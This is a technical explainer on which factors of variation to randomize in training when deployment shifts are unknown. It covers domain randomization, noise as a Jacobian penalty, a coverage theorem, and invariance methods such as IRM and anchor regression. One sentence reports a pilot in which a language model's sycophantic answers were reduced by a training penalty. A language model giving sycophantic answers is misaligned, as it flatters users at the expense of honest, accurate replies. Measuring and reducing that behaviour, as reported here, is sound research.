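# Choosing which factors to vary in training when deployment shifts are unknown

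## What it means to vary a factor in training

Machine-learning models often fail when the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training. To reduce this problem, developers commonly vary the training conditions on purpose. They change the lighting, friction, image noise or prompt format from one training example to the next, so that the model depends less on any one setting. They usually have to choose which conditions to vary before they know how the conditions of use will differ.

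In a hypothetical example, a robot arm learns in a simulator to pick metal parts off a table. For every simulated attempt, the developers draw new lamp positions, a new brightness and a new friction coefficient for the parts. They keep the simulated camera 1.20 metres above the table because the camera in their lab hangs there. A factory buys the arm and mounts its camera at 1.35 metres. The arm copes with the factory's different lamps and oilier parts. But from the higher camera, every part looks smaller and appears in a different place, so the gripper closes a few centimetres to one side of it.

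Lighting, friction and camera height are *factors of variation*, conditions that can differ between situations. The *range* of a factor is the interval or distribution from which its training values come. In this story, the range for camera height was a single value. The *deployment shift* is the difference between the training conditions and the conditions of use. Here it consists of the new lamps, the oil and the higher camera.

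A *nuisance factor* is one that can change without changing the correct answer or action. *Invariance* to a factor means that a model's output stays the same when that factor changes. Lighting is a nuisance factor for the arm, and so is camera height, since raising the camera does not move the part. To keep its grasps invariant to camera height, the network has to work out the height from the image and correct for it, so invariance does not mean that it can ignore the factor. Friction is harder to classify, because a slippery part may need a firmer grip, which would change the correct action.

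Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, formalise this by treating each input as the product of a set of attributes, such as shape, colour or the hospital that took a mammogram. One attribute is the label and the others are nuisances. Which ones are nuisances depends on the task, so colour is a nuisance when the model has to name shapes but the label when it has to name colours. A shift changes how often the attributes occur, but not the process that turns them into images. Their definition of a shift to unseen values requires the training data to contain more than one value of the attribute, because otherwise the model cannot learn invariance to it. A classifier trained on red and blue shapes meets this condition and has some chance with green ones, whereas the arm with its single camera height does not meet it.

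The last term is *coverage*, which training variation provides for a shift when it includes variation along every direction in which deployment moves. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) illustrates this with points in a plane whose labels depend only on the vertical coordinate, while deployment noise pushes the points sideways. Training that reduces sensitivity to vertical movement does not reduce sensitivity to sideways movement. Coverage concerns directions, not distances, so if the developers had moved the camera up and down by a centimetre, they would have covered that direction, though a centimetre might not have been enough.

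### Three ways to supply variation

*Domain randomization* means training in a simulator whose visual or physical parameters the developers draw at random. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) list the usual parameters in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, including body masses and shapes, friction, motor delays, sensor noise, colours, illumination and camera position. Most developers draw the values at the start of each episode and keep them fixed until it ends. Ordinary training adjusts the policy parameters θ to maximise the expected return J(θ, ξ) in one simulated world with parameters ξ. Randomized training maximises the average of J(θ, ξ) over many worlds, with ξ drawn from a distribution p(ξ) that the developers choose. Any parameter they leave out of ξ keeps its default value in every world.

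*Data augmentation* adds altered copies of training examples that keep the original label. For example, a developer might rotate a picture of a handwritten 3 by a few degrees and still label it 3. This needs no simulator, but it can vary only factors that software can change in a finished example. A program can easily darken a photograph of a table, but it cannot easily show the same table from 15 centimetres higher, and it cannot change the friction in a grasp that a robot has already made.

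Developers can also collect data from several *environments*, meaning sources with their own conditions, such as hospitals that use different scanners and tissue stains. Factors then vary whether or not anyone has named them, which neither of the other methods can offer. However, developers have less control over what varies, and collecting the data is expensive. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, report that collecting roughly 130,000 episodes for RT-1, a robot-control model, took 17 months and 13 robots. Teams have since pooled recordings from many robots, and the two large collections that He and Xu cite hold about a million trajectories each. Even pooled data contains no variation in a condition that was the same at every site.

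### Three degrees of ignorance

Developers can be ignorant of a coming shift to different degrees. In the mildest case, they know which factor will change but not its value, so they only have to choose a range to train on. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck across a table, and did little to match the simulator to the real robot. They knew that friction would matter, so they sampled the puck's friction coefficient between 0.1 and 5. They also sampled the mass of each link of the arm between a quarter and four times its default value.

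A developer may have a list of factors but not know which will change in deployment, or which changes will hurt performance. Peng and colleagues had 95 such parameters for a robot arm that pushes a puck. To find out what each group of parameters contributed, they trained further policies with one group held fixed and tested them on the real arm. The policy trained with everything varied succeeded in 89% of trials. The rate fell to 48% with puck friction fixed, 64% with the arm's link masses fixed, and 29% with the time between actions fixed. Each of these policies had only 17 to 28 trials, so the exact order is uncertain, but the drop for timing is too large to be due to chance. Most people would not name timing first as a factor in a pushing task.

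The worst case is a factor that nobody listed. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes physical effects that simulators of the time left out, such as bending bodies, play in the gears, wear and the movement of fluids. A developer cannot randomize the wear on a gear if the simulator has no parameter for it. Other missing factors are easy to simulate, but nobody thought of them, as happened with the factory's camera.

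Methods for the first two cases do not automatically solve this one. Widening the range of friction, for example, adds no variation in camera height, and a procedure that ranks candidate factors by importance can rank only those it is given. Rajput defines coverage starting from the directions in which deployment shifts, but offers no general method for finding those directions from data.

Some researchers have been more hopeful. Muratore and colleagues quote the roboticist Nick Jakobi's 1997 hypothesis that a controller that works reliably under enough simulated noise will transfer to the real world, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation. Tobin and colleagues similarly write that, with enough variability, reality may look to the model like one more variation. Some results seem to support this. Tobin's team trained a detector to find a can of Spam among simple geometric shapes,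 then surrounded the real can with other groceries, and the robot still picked it up in 9 of 10 trials. Peng's team attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, and the success rate did not fall.

These results are good, but they provide limited evidence about unlisted factors. Tobin's list included the number, shape and texture of the surrounding objects, so the groceries were mostly new values of factors that had already varied. The packet of chips mainly changed friction, which Peng's team had varied fiftyfold, though the packet also altered the contact in other ways that nobody had simulated. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, takes the more cautious view that randomization can help when the real system falls within or near the variations in training, but guarantees nothing for arbitrary conditions.

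A factor can also move from one case to another as soon as somebody thinks of it. Tobin's team varied camera position by placing the simulated camera at random inside a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres around its expected position, so no training image came from more than 5 centimetres above that point. If the developers of the factory arm had copied this box, they would have varied camera height, but a camera 15 centimetres too high would still have been well outside the range.

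### Why developers cannot vary everything

Varying every factor is difficult, even when nobody knows what will change, because each added factor multiplies the number of combinations. Ten factors with five values each give 5^10 combinations, or about 9.8 million. The 130,000 episodes collected for RT-1 would supply one episode for every 75 of them. Simulated episodes take far less time to produce, and He and Xu put the speed-up from running simulation and learning together on a graphics processor at two to three orders of magnitude. But each further factor with five values multiplies the work by five, so even a thousandfold speed-up allows for only about four more factors.

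Nobody trains on every combination of factor values. Peng and colleagues trained each policy on about 100 million simulated steps, or roughly a million episodes, while their 95 parameters would have 2^95 combinations (about 4 × 10^28) with only two values each. Their method still worked. Random draws gave each parameter many values, and the network interpolated to cover most of the combinations. Muratore and colleagues warn that the computation needed to estimate average performance grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and they advise starting with a small set. Their warning seems too pessimistic for a task as short as pushing a puck in a simulator as fast as Peng's.

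Random draws miss rare combinations of factor values. Suppose a policy fails only when three independent factors all lie in the top tenth of their ranges. That happens in one episode in a thousand, so a million episodes contain about a thousand examples to learn from. If the failure requires ten such factors, it happens in one episode in ten billion, and a million episodes will almost certainly not include it.

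Varying factors over a wide range has drawbacks even when compute is plentiful. Lee notes that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may act conservatively on the ordinary robot, and that it can learn the wrong invariances from implausible combinations of parameters.

Some factors carry information that the task needs. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a small rotation, but half a turn makes it a 9. Tobin's team kept the height of the table fixed because they were estimating positions from a single uncalibrated camera, and with the height known, the detector only had to place each object on a plane. However, randomizing a factor does not always remove sensitivity to it, because a network with memory can sometimes learn to infer the factor and adapt. In the puck task, the right push depends on friction, so Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier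 steps and could infer the friction from how the puck had moved so far. On the real robot it succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, compared with 67% of 12 for a network without memory trained on the same randomized worlds.

### Early history

The practice is older than deep learning. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, credits Sietsma and Dow with showing in 1991 that random noise on the inputs can improve a network's performance on new data, and proves that small input noise acts as a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its inputs. Also in 1991, Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, introduced a method in which the developer picks a transformation that should not affect the output, such as a small rotation of a digit, and training pushes the derivative of the output along that transformation towards zero. They compared this with the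 established technique of training on distorted copies, which they criticised because the copies closely resemble the originals and slow learning down, and because the user has to choose how strong the distortion should be. In robotics, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulations with no noise, with the noise level they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that level. They scored by eye how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated behaviour, and found very good matches at realistic noise levels. Muratore and colleagues call this arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot.

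Early roboticists mostly added noise to sensors and motors. Newer work randomizes the parameters of the simulator itself, following a pattern set by two papers from 2017. Tobin and colleagues randomized the textures, lights, distracting objects, camera position and image noise in simulated images. A detector trained only on these crude images located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The team then left out one kind of variation at a time. Without distracting objects in training, the average error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Without camera variation it rose only to 2.4, but the real camera never moved during the test, so this result is weak evidence about how the detector would handle a moved camera. Peng and colleagues randomized the simulator's physics, and their comparison policy, trained without randomization, failed in all ten of its trials on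 the real arm. Later systems added refinements such as automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes training on widely varied parameters as one of the most common ways to overcome the mismatch between simulator and robot, and NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a simulator with built-in tools for it.

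## Why a direction left out of training can stay a weakness

Varying a factor in training makes a model less sensitive to it, and a short calculation gives the size of this effect for small changes. That calculation gives zero for any direction in which the training inputs never vary. The harm depends on how sensitive the model initially is in that direction, and on how well a theorem about linear models describes neural networks.

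### How noise becomes a penalty

Suppose a model turns an input x into an output y(x), and training minimises the squared error ½‖y(x) − t‖², where t is the correct output. The model's *Jacobian* J (unrelated to the return J(θ, ξ) of the previous section) is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. A small change δ in the input therefore changes the output by about Jδ.

Now a developer adds a fresh random δ to the input each time the model trains on it. These changes average zero, and their covariance matrix Σ' records how much they vary in each direction. Expanding the output to second order gives

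y(x + δ) ≈ y + Jδ + ½δᵀHδ,

where H contains the second derivatives, which measure curvature. Substituting this into the squared error and dropping everything beyond second order gives

½‖y − t‖² + (y − t)·Jδ + ½‖Jδ‖² + ½(y − t)·δᵀHδ.

Finally, averaging over δ leaves the ordinary loss ½‖y − t‖² unchanged and removes the term (y − t)·Jδ, because δ has mean zero. Since ‖Jδ‖² equals δᵀJᵀJδ and the average of δδᵀ is Σ', the term ½‖Jδ‖² becomes ½Tr(JᵀJΣ'), where the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

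That leaves the curvature term, and Bishop showed that it hardly matters at the optimum. A flexible enough network with plenty of data ends up predicting the average target for each input, give or take a deviation about as small as the noise variance. The curvature term multiplies this deviation by the noise variance once more, so for small noise the product is negligible. Single errors may stay large as long as they cancel on average. The result is

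average loss with noise ≈ ordinary loss + ½Tr(JᵀJΣ').

Bishop derived this for noise that has the same strength in every input. Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026) extend it to any covariance in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*. They drop the curvature term if the model is nearly linear along the noise or already fits the example well. Because the fit improves during training, the formula becomes more accurate in the later stages.

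If δ moves only along a direction u, with variance s², the penalty is ½s²‖Ju‖², half the variance times the squared slope along u. Doubling s, the typical size of the change, quadruples the penalty. A direction with no variance adds nothing to the penalty, however steep the model is along it.

Ballyk and colleagues used this to target eye movements and heartbeats, which are known to contaminate magnetic recordings of brain activity. Working with recordings of one person imagining digits, they separated out these disturbances, rescaled them and mixed them back into cleaned recordings from other trials. With ten trials averaged together, this raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points over training on the real data alone.

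Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy rather than squared error, and for them the penalty also depends on the model's confidence. In the two-class case, Bishop's formula weights the squared slope of the model's raw score by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This weight is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Training with small noise therefore does little to reduce the slope near examples the model already classifies confidently, even if a larger shift would change the prediction.

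### The coverage theorem

A missing penalty does no harm if the model has no slope in that direction, but it often has one because the task requires it. The factory arm, for example, has to react to where a part appears in the image, and that position also depends on the camera's height.

A direction can also stay a weakness because it happens to correlate with the label in the training data. In *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, Rajput (2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray classifier whose training images contain scanner artefacts that correlate with the diagnosis. Rajput analyses a linear model in which a nuisance helps to predict the label with strength ρ. The most accurate predictor must use the nuisance, so its representation changes when the nuisance does. Under noise of variance σ², the average squared change in the representation is at least σ²ρ²/L², where L limits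 how strongly the final layer can amplify the representation. More data or a larger network does not lower this bound.

In *The Matching Principle*, Rajput asks which training variation would remove such sensitivity. Let Δ be the change that deployment makes to an input without changing its label, and let Σ_task be the second moment of these changes, the average of ΔΔᵀ. *Drift* is the average squared distance by which Δ moves the model's representation, which the expansion above approximates as Tr(JᵀJΣ_task). Drift in deployment therefore depends on the model's slopes weighted by Σ_task, whereas training penalises them weighted by Σ'.

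Rajput answers the question exactly for a linear model with weights w. Let v be the weights that training would choose without any penalty, and let moving away from them cost ½‖w − v‖². Training then minimises ½‖w − v‖² + λwᵀΣ'w, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives (w − v) + 2λΣ'w = 0, and therefore

w = (I + 2λΣ')⁻¹v.

Along an axis where the training variation has variance μ, this divides the original weight by 1 + 2λμ. If μ is zero, the weight stays the same whatever the value of λ.

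The *range* of Σ_task is the set of all directions that deployment's changes can combine to produce (a different sense from the range of a factor's values). By the theorem, as λ grows without limit, the worst-case drift over all v goes to zero if and only if the range of Σ' contains the range of Σ_task. If training leaves out one of deployment's directions, then for some v a fixed amount of drift remains however large λ is, although a model whose v has no weight in that direction avoids this drift. If the training variation covers every direction, drift shrinks in proportion to 1/λ², and dividing the variation poorly among the directions changes only the constant factor.

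Besides the linear model and the unlimited λ, the theorem requires labels to stay the same under the shift, so Rajput excludes shifts that change them, as a rise in friction might for the arm. Camera height is a harder case because it is a nuisance factor, but changing it affects the pixels in much the same way as moving the part. Penalizing sensitivity to that pixel change would also make the arm worse at locating parts. Training with many camera heights avoids this if the network can infer the height from other cues, such as the edges of the table.

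For nonlinear networks, Rajput proves a weaker result. If an update changes only the slope along a direction left out of training, the penalty does not change to first order, so any pressure to reduce that slope must come from the task. But a real update usually changes slopes in many directions at once, so varying some directions in training could also protect against shifts along one that was left out.

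### A worked example

Suppose a linear model has two inputs, one horizontal and one vertical, with an original weight of 1 on each. Deployment moves the input horizontally with variance 1, so the drift is the square of the horizontal weight, and without a penalty the drift is 1. Let λ be 1, and let the developer distribute a total training variance of 2, which is the trace of Σ' and equals the average squared length of the random changes.

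| Where the training variance goes | Horizontal weight | Weight on each other input | Remaining drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All horizontal | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Half horizontal, half vertical | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| All vertical | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Evenly over 100 inputs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

If all the variance is on the vertical axis, the drift stays at 1 even if the developer raises λ to a million. Spreading the variance evenly over two inputs removes most of the drift, but it also cuts the vertical weight to a third, and the task may require that weight.

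When the variance is spread over 100 inputs, each axis receives only 0.02. This meets the theorem's condition, since no direction is missing, but it removes only 8% of the drift. To bring the drift back down to 0.11, the developer would need a total variance of 100, which would also cut every other weight to a third. In practice, the total doesn't have to stay fixed. If the developer adds noise of the same strength to every pixel, the total variance grows with the number of pixels, but the noise then also shrinks the weights that the task needs.

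A limited budget can even justify leaving out a factor that the developer knows will barely move in deployment. Suppose deployment also shifts the input slightly along a second nuisance axis, on which the model again has a weight of 1. Rajput's formula for the best division assigns no variance to this axis if its deployment variance is below 1/125 of the horizontal variance. The same variance would remove more drift on the horizontal axis, and skipping the minor axis leaves less than 0.008 of additional drift.

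### What happened in neural networks

Rajput tested the theory on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, by adding strong random disturbances to the test images along 16 chosen directions. An unprotected network classified 39.9% of the disturbed images correctly. Protection along the wrong directions raised this to 44.1%, spreading the protection evenly raised it to 65.5%, and protection along the right directions raised it to 75.8%, each averaged over five runs. The theorem predicts this order, but the method was given the 16 directions in advance and removed them by projection rather than through a penalty during training.

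The advantage of the right directions mostly disappeared with an ordinary trained penalty. The table shows Rajput's results for this and four other tests under disturbed conditions.

| Test with a trained penalty | No penalty | Right directions | Even spread | Wrong directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, accuracy | 44.0% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Activity from motion sensors, balanced accuracy | 27.9% | 41.0% | 40.8% | 34.9% |
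| Depth from photographs, relative error (lower is better) | 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.211 |
| Speech recognition, word errors (lower is better) | 23.3% | 14.6% | not reported | 14.0% |
| Matching pieces of code after renaming, share of accuracy kept | 83.0% | 93.8% | not reported | 73.8% |

On the clothing images, a penalty along the wrong directions improved results by 17.8 points, though the linear theorem predicts no improvement. Results varied by three to six points between runs, so the three penalties are hard to tell apart. The wrong directions remained competitive even when Rajput raised the penalty to 64 times its original strength. The directions in a network probably share so many weights that flattening the network along some of them also flattens it along others. If so, a deep network can accidentally gain some protection along a direction that training didn't vary, which the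 linear theorem rules out.

In the depth test, all the penalised models also trained on the same random changes of lighting and colour, which probably caused most of the improvement. In the speech test, a second run of ordinary training without any penalty reached a word error rate of 13.9%, so the penalty probably did not cause the improvement.

The code test gives the best support for choosing directions carefully, but Rajput ran it only once. The model had to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, which doesn't depend on variable names. Penalising sensitivity to names helped, while penalising sensitivity to the features that carry the answer was worse than using no penalty.

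In Rajput's tests, training with a penalty beat training without one on all fifteen main measures. But the type of penalty differed from test to test, so this shows only that some penalty usually beats none. Comparisons with established methods were mixed. One such method, adversarial training, searches for the small input changes that most increase the model's error and trains on them. Rajput compared it with a penalty along the directions of such attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The penalised model did better on clean images (81.0% against 64.7%) and under random noise (73.8% against 62.2%). Under attack it scored only 16.6%, against 44.6% for adversarial training and 22.2% for no protection. The penalty had cut drift along the attack directions by about four-fifths, so low drift did not guarantee correct answers.

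On chest X-rays, a related adversarial method had 81.7% accuracy under the worst shift, compared with 69.2% for an even penalty and 62.5% for no penalty. In a small pilot with a language model, a penalty along directions of writing style reduced sycophantic answers from 38.5% to 13.5%, but an even penalty reduced them to 5.8%.

### Even spread as a default

When developers do not know which directions will shift, Rajput advises them to spread the penalty evenly, for example by adding independent Gaussian noise of equal strength to every input. An even spread has some variance in every direction, and in the linear model it always reduces drift. Roboticists do something similar when they push a simulated robot with random forces.

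This argument assumes that deployment adds a small random change that does not depend on the input. An object that blocks part of a photograph violates this assumption, because it deletes many pixels at once and the size of the change depends on what was there. Rajput trained networks to locate body joints in photographs and then covered parts of the pictures. An even penalty raised the share of joints located correctly from 47.4% to 51.6% in clean pictures, but lowered it from 34.0% to 28.0% under heavy occlusion. Rajput attributes the drop to occlusion falling outside the additive model. That is plausible, because slopes measured around an intact picture are a poor guide to a picture with a large piece missing. Occlusion is common in photographs, and a developer who followed the default advice would have made the model worse at handling it.

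Training a classifier with noise can reduce its accuracy on other kinds of image corruption. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Gaussian noise and tested it on 15 kinds of corruption. Average accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, mostly because of large gains on noisy images, but accuracy fell from 90% to 72% in fog and from 82% to 57% under changed contrast.

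Yin and colleagues explain this in terms of spatial frequency. Fog and contrast mainly alter an image's low frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so the noise obscures fine detail first, and the network learns to rely more on the broad patches. When they tested the classifier trained with Gaussian noise on images with noise only at the lowest frequencies, it made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. Its training noise had covered those frequencies, so the coverage condition was met. The linear model does not predict this result because each of its weights can only shrink, whereas a network can compensate for a weakened cue by relying more on another.

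Training on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency did no better. The model became more robust to additive changes at low frequencies, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Real fog is not independent random noise added to a picture, and matching its strength at each frequency does not reproduce its structure. This is probably the strongest evidence here that coverage, as the theorem defines it, is not enough for protection.

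Training with Gaussian noise did even worse on video. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021), it reduced accuracy on 10 of 12 kinds of corruption and helped only with rain and shot noise, a grainy noise much like the training noise. The researchers suspect that adding separate noise to every frame creates false signs of movement.

Other results favour the default. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that well-tuned Gaussian noise also improved an ImageNet classifier's average accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions. A single well-chosen noise strength worked better on these than a mixture of strengths. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet results, however, Gaussian noise barely changed average accuracy on the nine corruptions other than noise. It was 53.7%, compared with 53.5% for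 ordinary training, as gains on frosted glass offset losses on fog and contrast.

Training with even noise is therefore a reasonable first step when nothing is known about the shift and the inputs are not video, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to any particular factor. A developer who can simulate occlusion or fog should test the model on each separately, since the noise may have made it worse at handling either.

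### Combining a guess with a safety margin

A developer who has some idea of the coming shift can put most of the training variation in that direction and a little in every other. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) derives this rule from a bound on how much a fixed model's error rate fluctuates during deployment. The bound grows with the speed of the inputs times the model's slope in the direction they move. This is a reason to penalise the slope strongly along the expected movement and more weakly in other directions, in case the expectation is incomplete.

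Landers tested the rule on chemical sensors whose readings drift with age. The data had 128 measurements per sample and came in ten batches ordered by time. Landers estimated four main directions of drift before the deployment period began. A penalty along these directions did better than penalties along ten random sets of four. Adding the weaker penalty in the other directions improved the loss and its stability in all ten runs, and kept considerably more accuracy than a penalty of equal strength in every direction. Unlike most of Rajput's trained penalties, this one clearly benefited from using the right directions, perhaps because ageing sensors keep drifting in much the same way.

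In the worked example with two inputs, a safety margin adds little drift in the expected direction. Moving 0.5 of the total variance of 2 from the horizontal axis to the vertical raises the horizontal drift from 0.04 to 0.06, but if deployment unexpectedly moves vertically, it reduces the drift from 1 to 0.25. With 100 inputs, the same total gives much less protection. Even if the developer spreads half of it across the 99 unexpected directions, the drift along any one of them falls only from 1 to 0.96. A useful margin in a high-dimensional problem needs a larger total variance, which again weakens features that the task needs.

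Both the strong penalty and the margin require an estimate of the directions in which deployment data will shift. When Rajput estimated the 16 clothing directions from samples of the disturbance, accuracy with projection was 76.2%, about as good as with the true directions. On Office-31, where the data shifts from online shop pictures of office objects to camera photographs, no small set of directions stood out, and one classifier's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.5% after the correction. Rajput already had examples of the shift in both cases, just as Landers had earlier readings from the same sensors. Without such examples, developers have to infer the directions from something else, such as differences between several environments.

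## What data from several environments can and cannot reveal

Invariance learning is meant to work without anyone naming the nuisance factors. Developers gather data in several environments and keep only the relationships between input and label that hold in all of them. A relationship that changes from one environment to the next probably depends on local circumstances, so the model should not rely on it, even if nobody can say what those circumstances are.

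*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of cow pictures. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. A network trained on the pooled pictures may learn to recognize cows by the green background, and then miss a cow on a beach. The change from 80% to 90% is a clue that the background is unreliable, whereas the shape of a cow identifies it equally well in both countries. Developers often shuffle such collections together before training, which removes the clue.

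### From causal tests to training penalties

Arjovsky and colleagues also use a small numerical system in which X₁ influences Y, and Y influences X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Let σ² be 10 in one environment and 20 in another. A regression that predicts Y from both inputs gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of exactly 1 in both. The regression on X₁ alone is much less accurate in training, with an average squared error of 10 in the first environment, compared with 0.91 for the regression on both inputs. But if something in deployment disturbs X₂, the error of the regression on both inputs has no upper limit.

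Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for stable rules by testing subsets of the inputs. They assume that in every environment e

Yᵉ = g(Xᵉ_S*, εᵉ),

where S* is the set of direct causes of Y, and the function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same everywhere. For each subset S, their method tests whether a single regression on S fits all environments with the same distribution of errors. Several subsets may pass, so the method reports only the inputs that appear in every passing subset:

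S(𝓔) = ⋂ {S : S passes in all environments 𝓔}.

If the environments barely differ, many subsets of the inputs pass the test and the method may identify no causes, but it rarely identifies a false one. A model that uses all the direct causes is safe against shifts of any size in the inputs, as long as Y depends on its causes in the same way. The developer doesn't need to know which inputs changed in each environment.

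In the small system above, the test would reject even the correct answer, because the noise in Y also changes between environments. The method needs inputs that are meaningful variables, such as the activity of individual genes, rather than single pixels, which don't cause anything of interest. Even 20 inputs give about a million subsets to test.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) replaces the search over subsets with a training objective for networks. The network computes a representation Φ of the input, and a classifier w turns it into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the average error in environment e, the objective is

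minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

This is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues train with a penalty instead:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here w is a number that multiplies the network's output, and the gradient measures whether an environment's error would fall if w moved away from 1. In the small system, a regression on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of about 0.94. The first environment's error would fall if the predictions were slightly smaller, and the second's if they were slightly larger, so the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero for the rule that uses only X₁. IRM is meant to handle shifts that include changes of any size in the inputs and limited changes in the noise of Y, as long as the average of Y given its direct causes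 stays the same.

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky's team coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The team flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network that saw only grey digits.

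The algorithm was not told that colour was the nuisance, but its designers had made the two training environments differ in that respect. Colour agreed with the label 80–90% of the time in training and only 10% of the time in the test. The result therefore shows that IRM can handle a value far outside the training range, but not that it can handle a factor that never varied in training. Minimising the error in the worst training environment would not achieve this. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that doing so is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the errors across the training environments, which would still produce a model that relies on colour. A developer who already suspects colour can recolour the training digits at random, a form of targeted augmentation.

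Full invariance can be too cautious, since real shifts are rarely unlimited. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise for linear models. An *anchor* A is a variable that records where the variation comes from, such as a hospital or a time period. Let r = Y − Xᵀb be the error of a model with weights b, and let P_A r be the part of that error that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

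E[(r − P_A r)²] + γE[(P_A r)²].

If the anchor is a hospital label, P_A r is the average error in each hospital. At γ = 1 the formula is ordinary least squares, and a larger γ puts more weight on differences between hospitals. Suppose one model has an error variance of 5 within each of two hospitals and average errors of +1 and −1, so its score is 5 + γ. Another model has a variance of 7 and no average error in either hospital, so its score is always 7. Least squares selects the first model, and anchor regression selects the second once γ exceeds 2.

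Anchor regression protects against shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, up to about √γ times the size of the training shifts. With γ = 25, a developer could expect protection against shifts about five times as large as those in training. Unlike the method of Peters and colleagues, anchor regression allows the anchor to affect Y directly.

### Why the environment labels matter

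All these methods need a record of which environment each example came from. Several researchers have tried to do without it by having an algorithm divide pooled data into environments. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions.

Their counterexample again uses coloured digits. In the first dataset, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, colour agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. If each dataset's two environments are pooled in equal parts, the datasets have identical statistics, with shape agreeing with the label in 75% of examples, colour in 85% and both in 63.75%. Any algorithm given only the pooled examples must treat the two datasets alike, although the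 stable feature is shape in the first and colour in the second.

Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both datasets and tested them in a new environment where the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
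| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL first trains an ordinary model, then infers environments from that model's mistakes. This works if the ordinary model relied on the unstable feature, as it did when shape was stable. When colour was stable, the ordinary model was already mostly right, and EIIL wrongly shifted it towards shape.

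Full environment labels aren't always necessary, because other records about each example can help an algorithm divide the data. Lin and colleagues show that these records must meet two conditions. The records must add no information about the label once the stable features are known, and for each unstable feature, they must allow at least one division of the data in which the feature's relationship to the label differs between groups.

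For instance, Lin and colleagues trained a model to identify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested it in Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 66.1% with their method using latitude and longitude as the extra record, and 62.5% with their method using climate data. They attribute the lower result with climate data to the first condition, since climate itself helps to predict what grows somewhere. Using more records can also help. In a smile-recognition task where the training data linked smiling to gender, accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one extra attribute, such as whether the person looked young, and 67.3% with seven.

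Developers can often record the time, place and equipment for each example with little effort, and these results are a good reason to do so. But the second condition cannot be met for a factor that never varied. If every lab in a shared robot dataset hangs its camera at the same height, all the methods above would accept a rule for locating parts that fails under the factory's higher camera.

### How many environments are enough

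Even with labels, a few environments may not expose every unstable feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model with two classes, some stable features, and dₑ features whose averages differ between environments. They prove that, for linear models, the best solution of the IRM objective uses only the stable features if and only if there are more than dₑ training environments (apart from degenerate cases).

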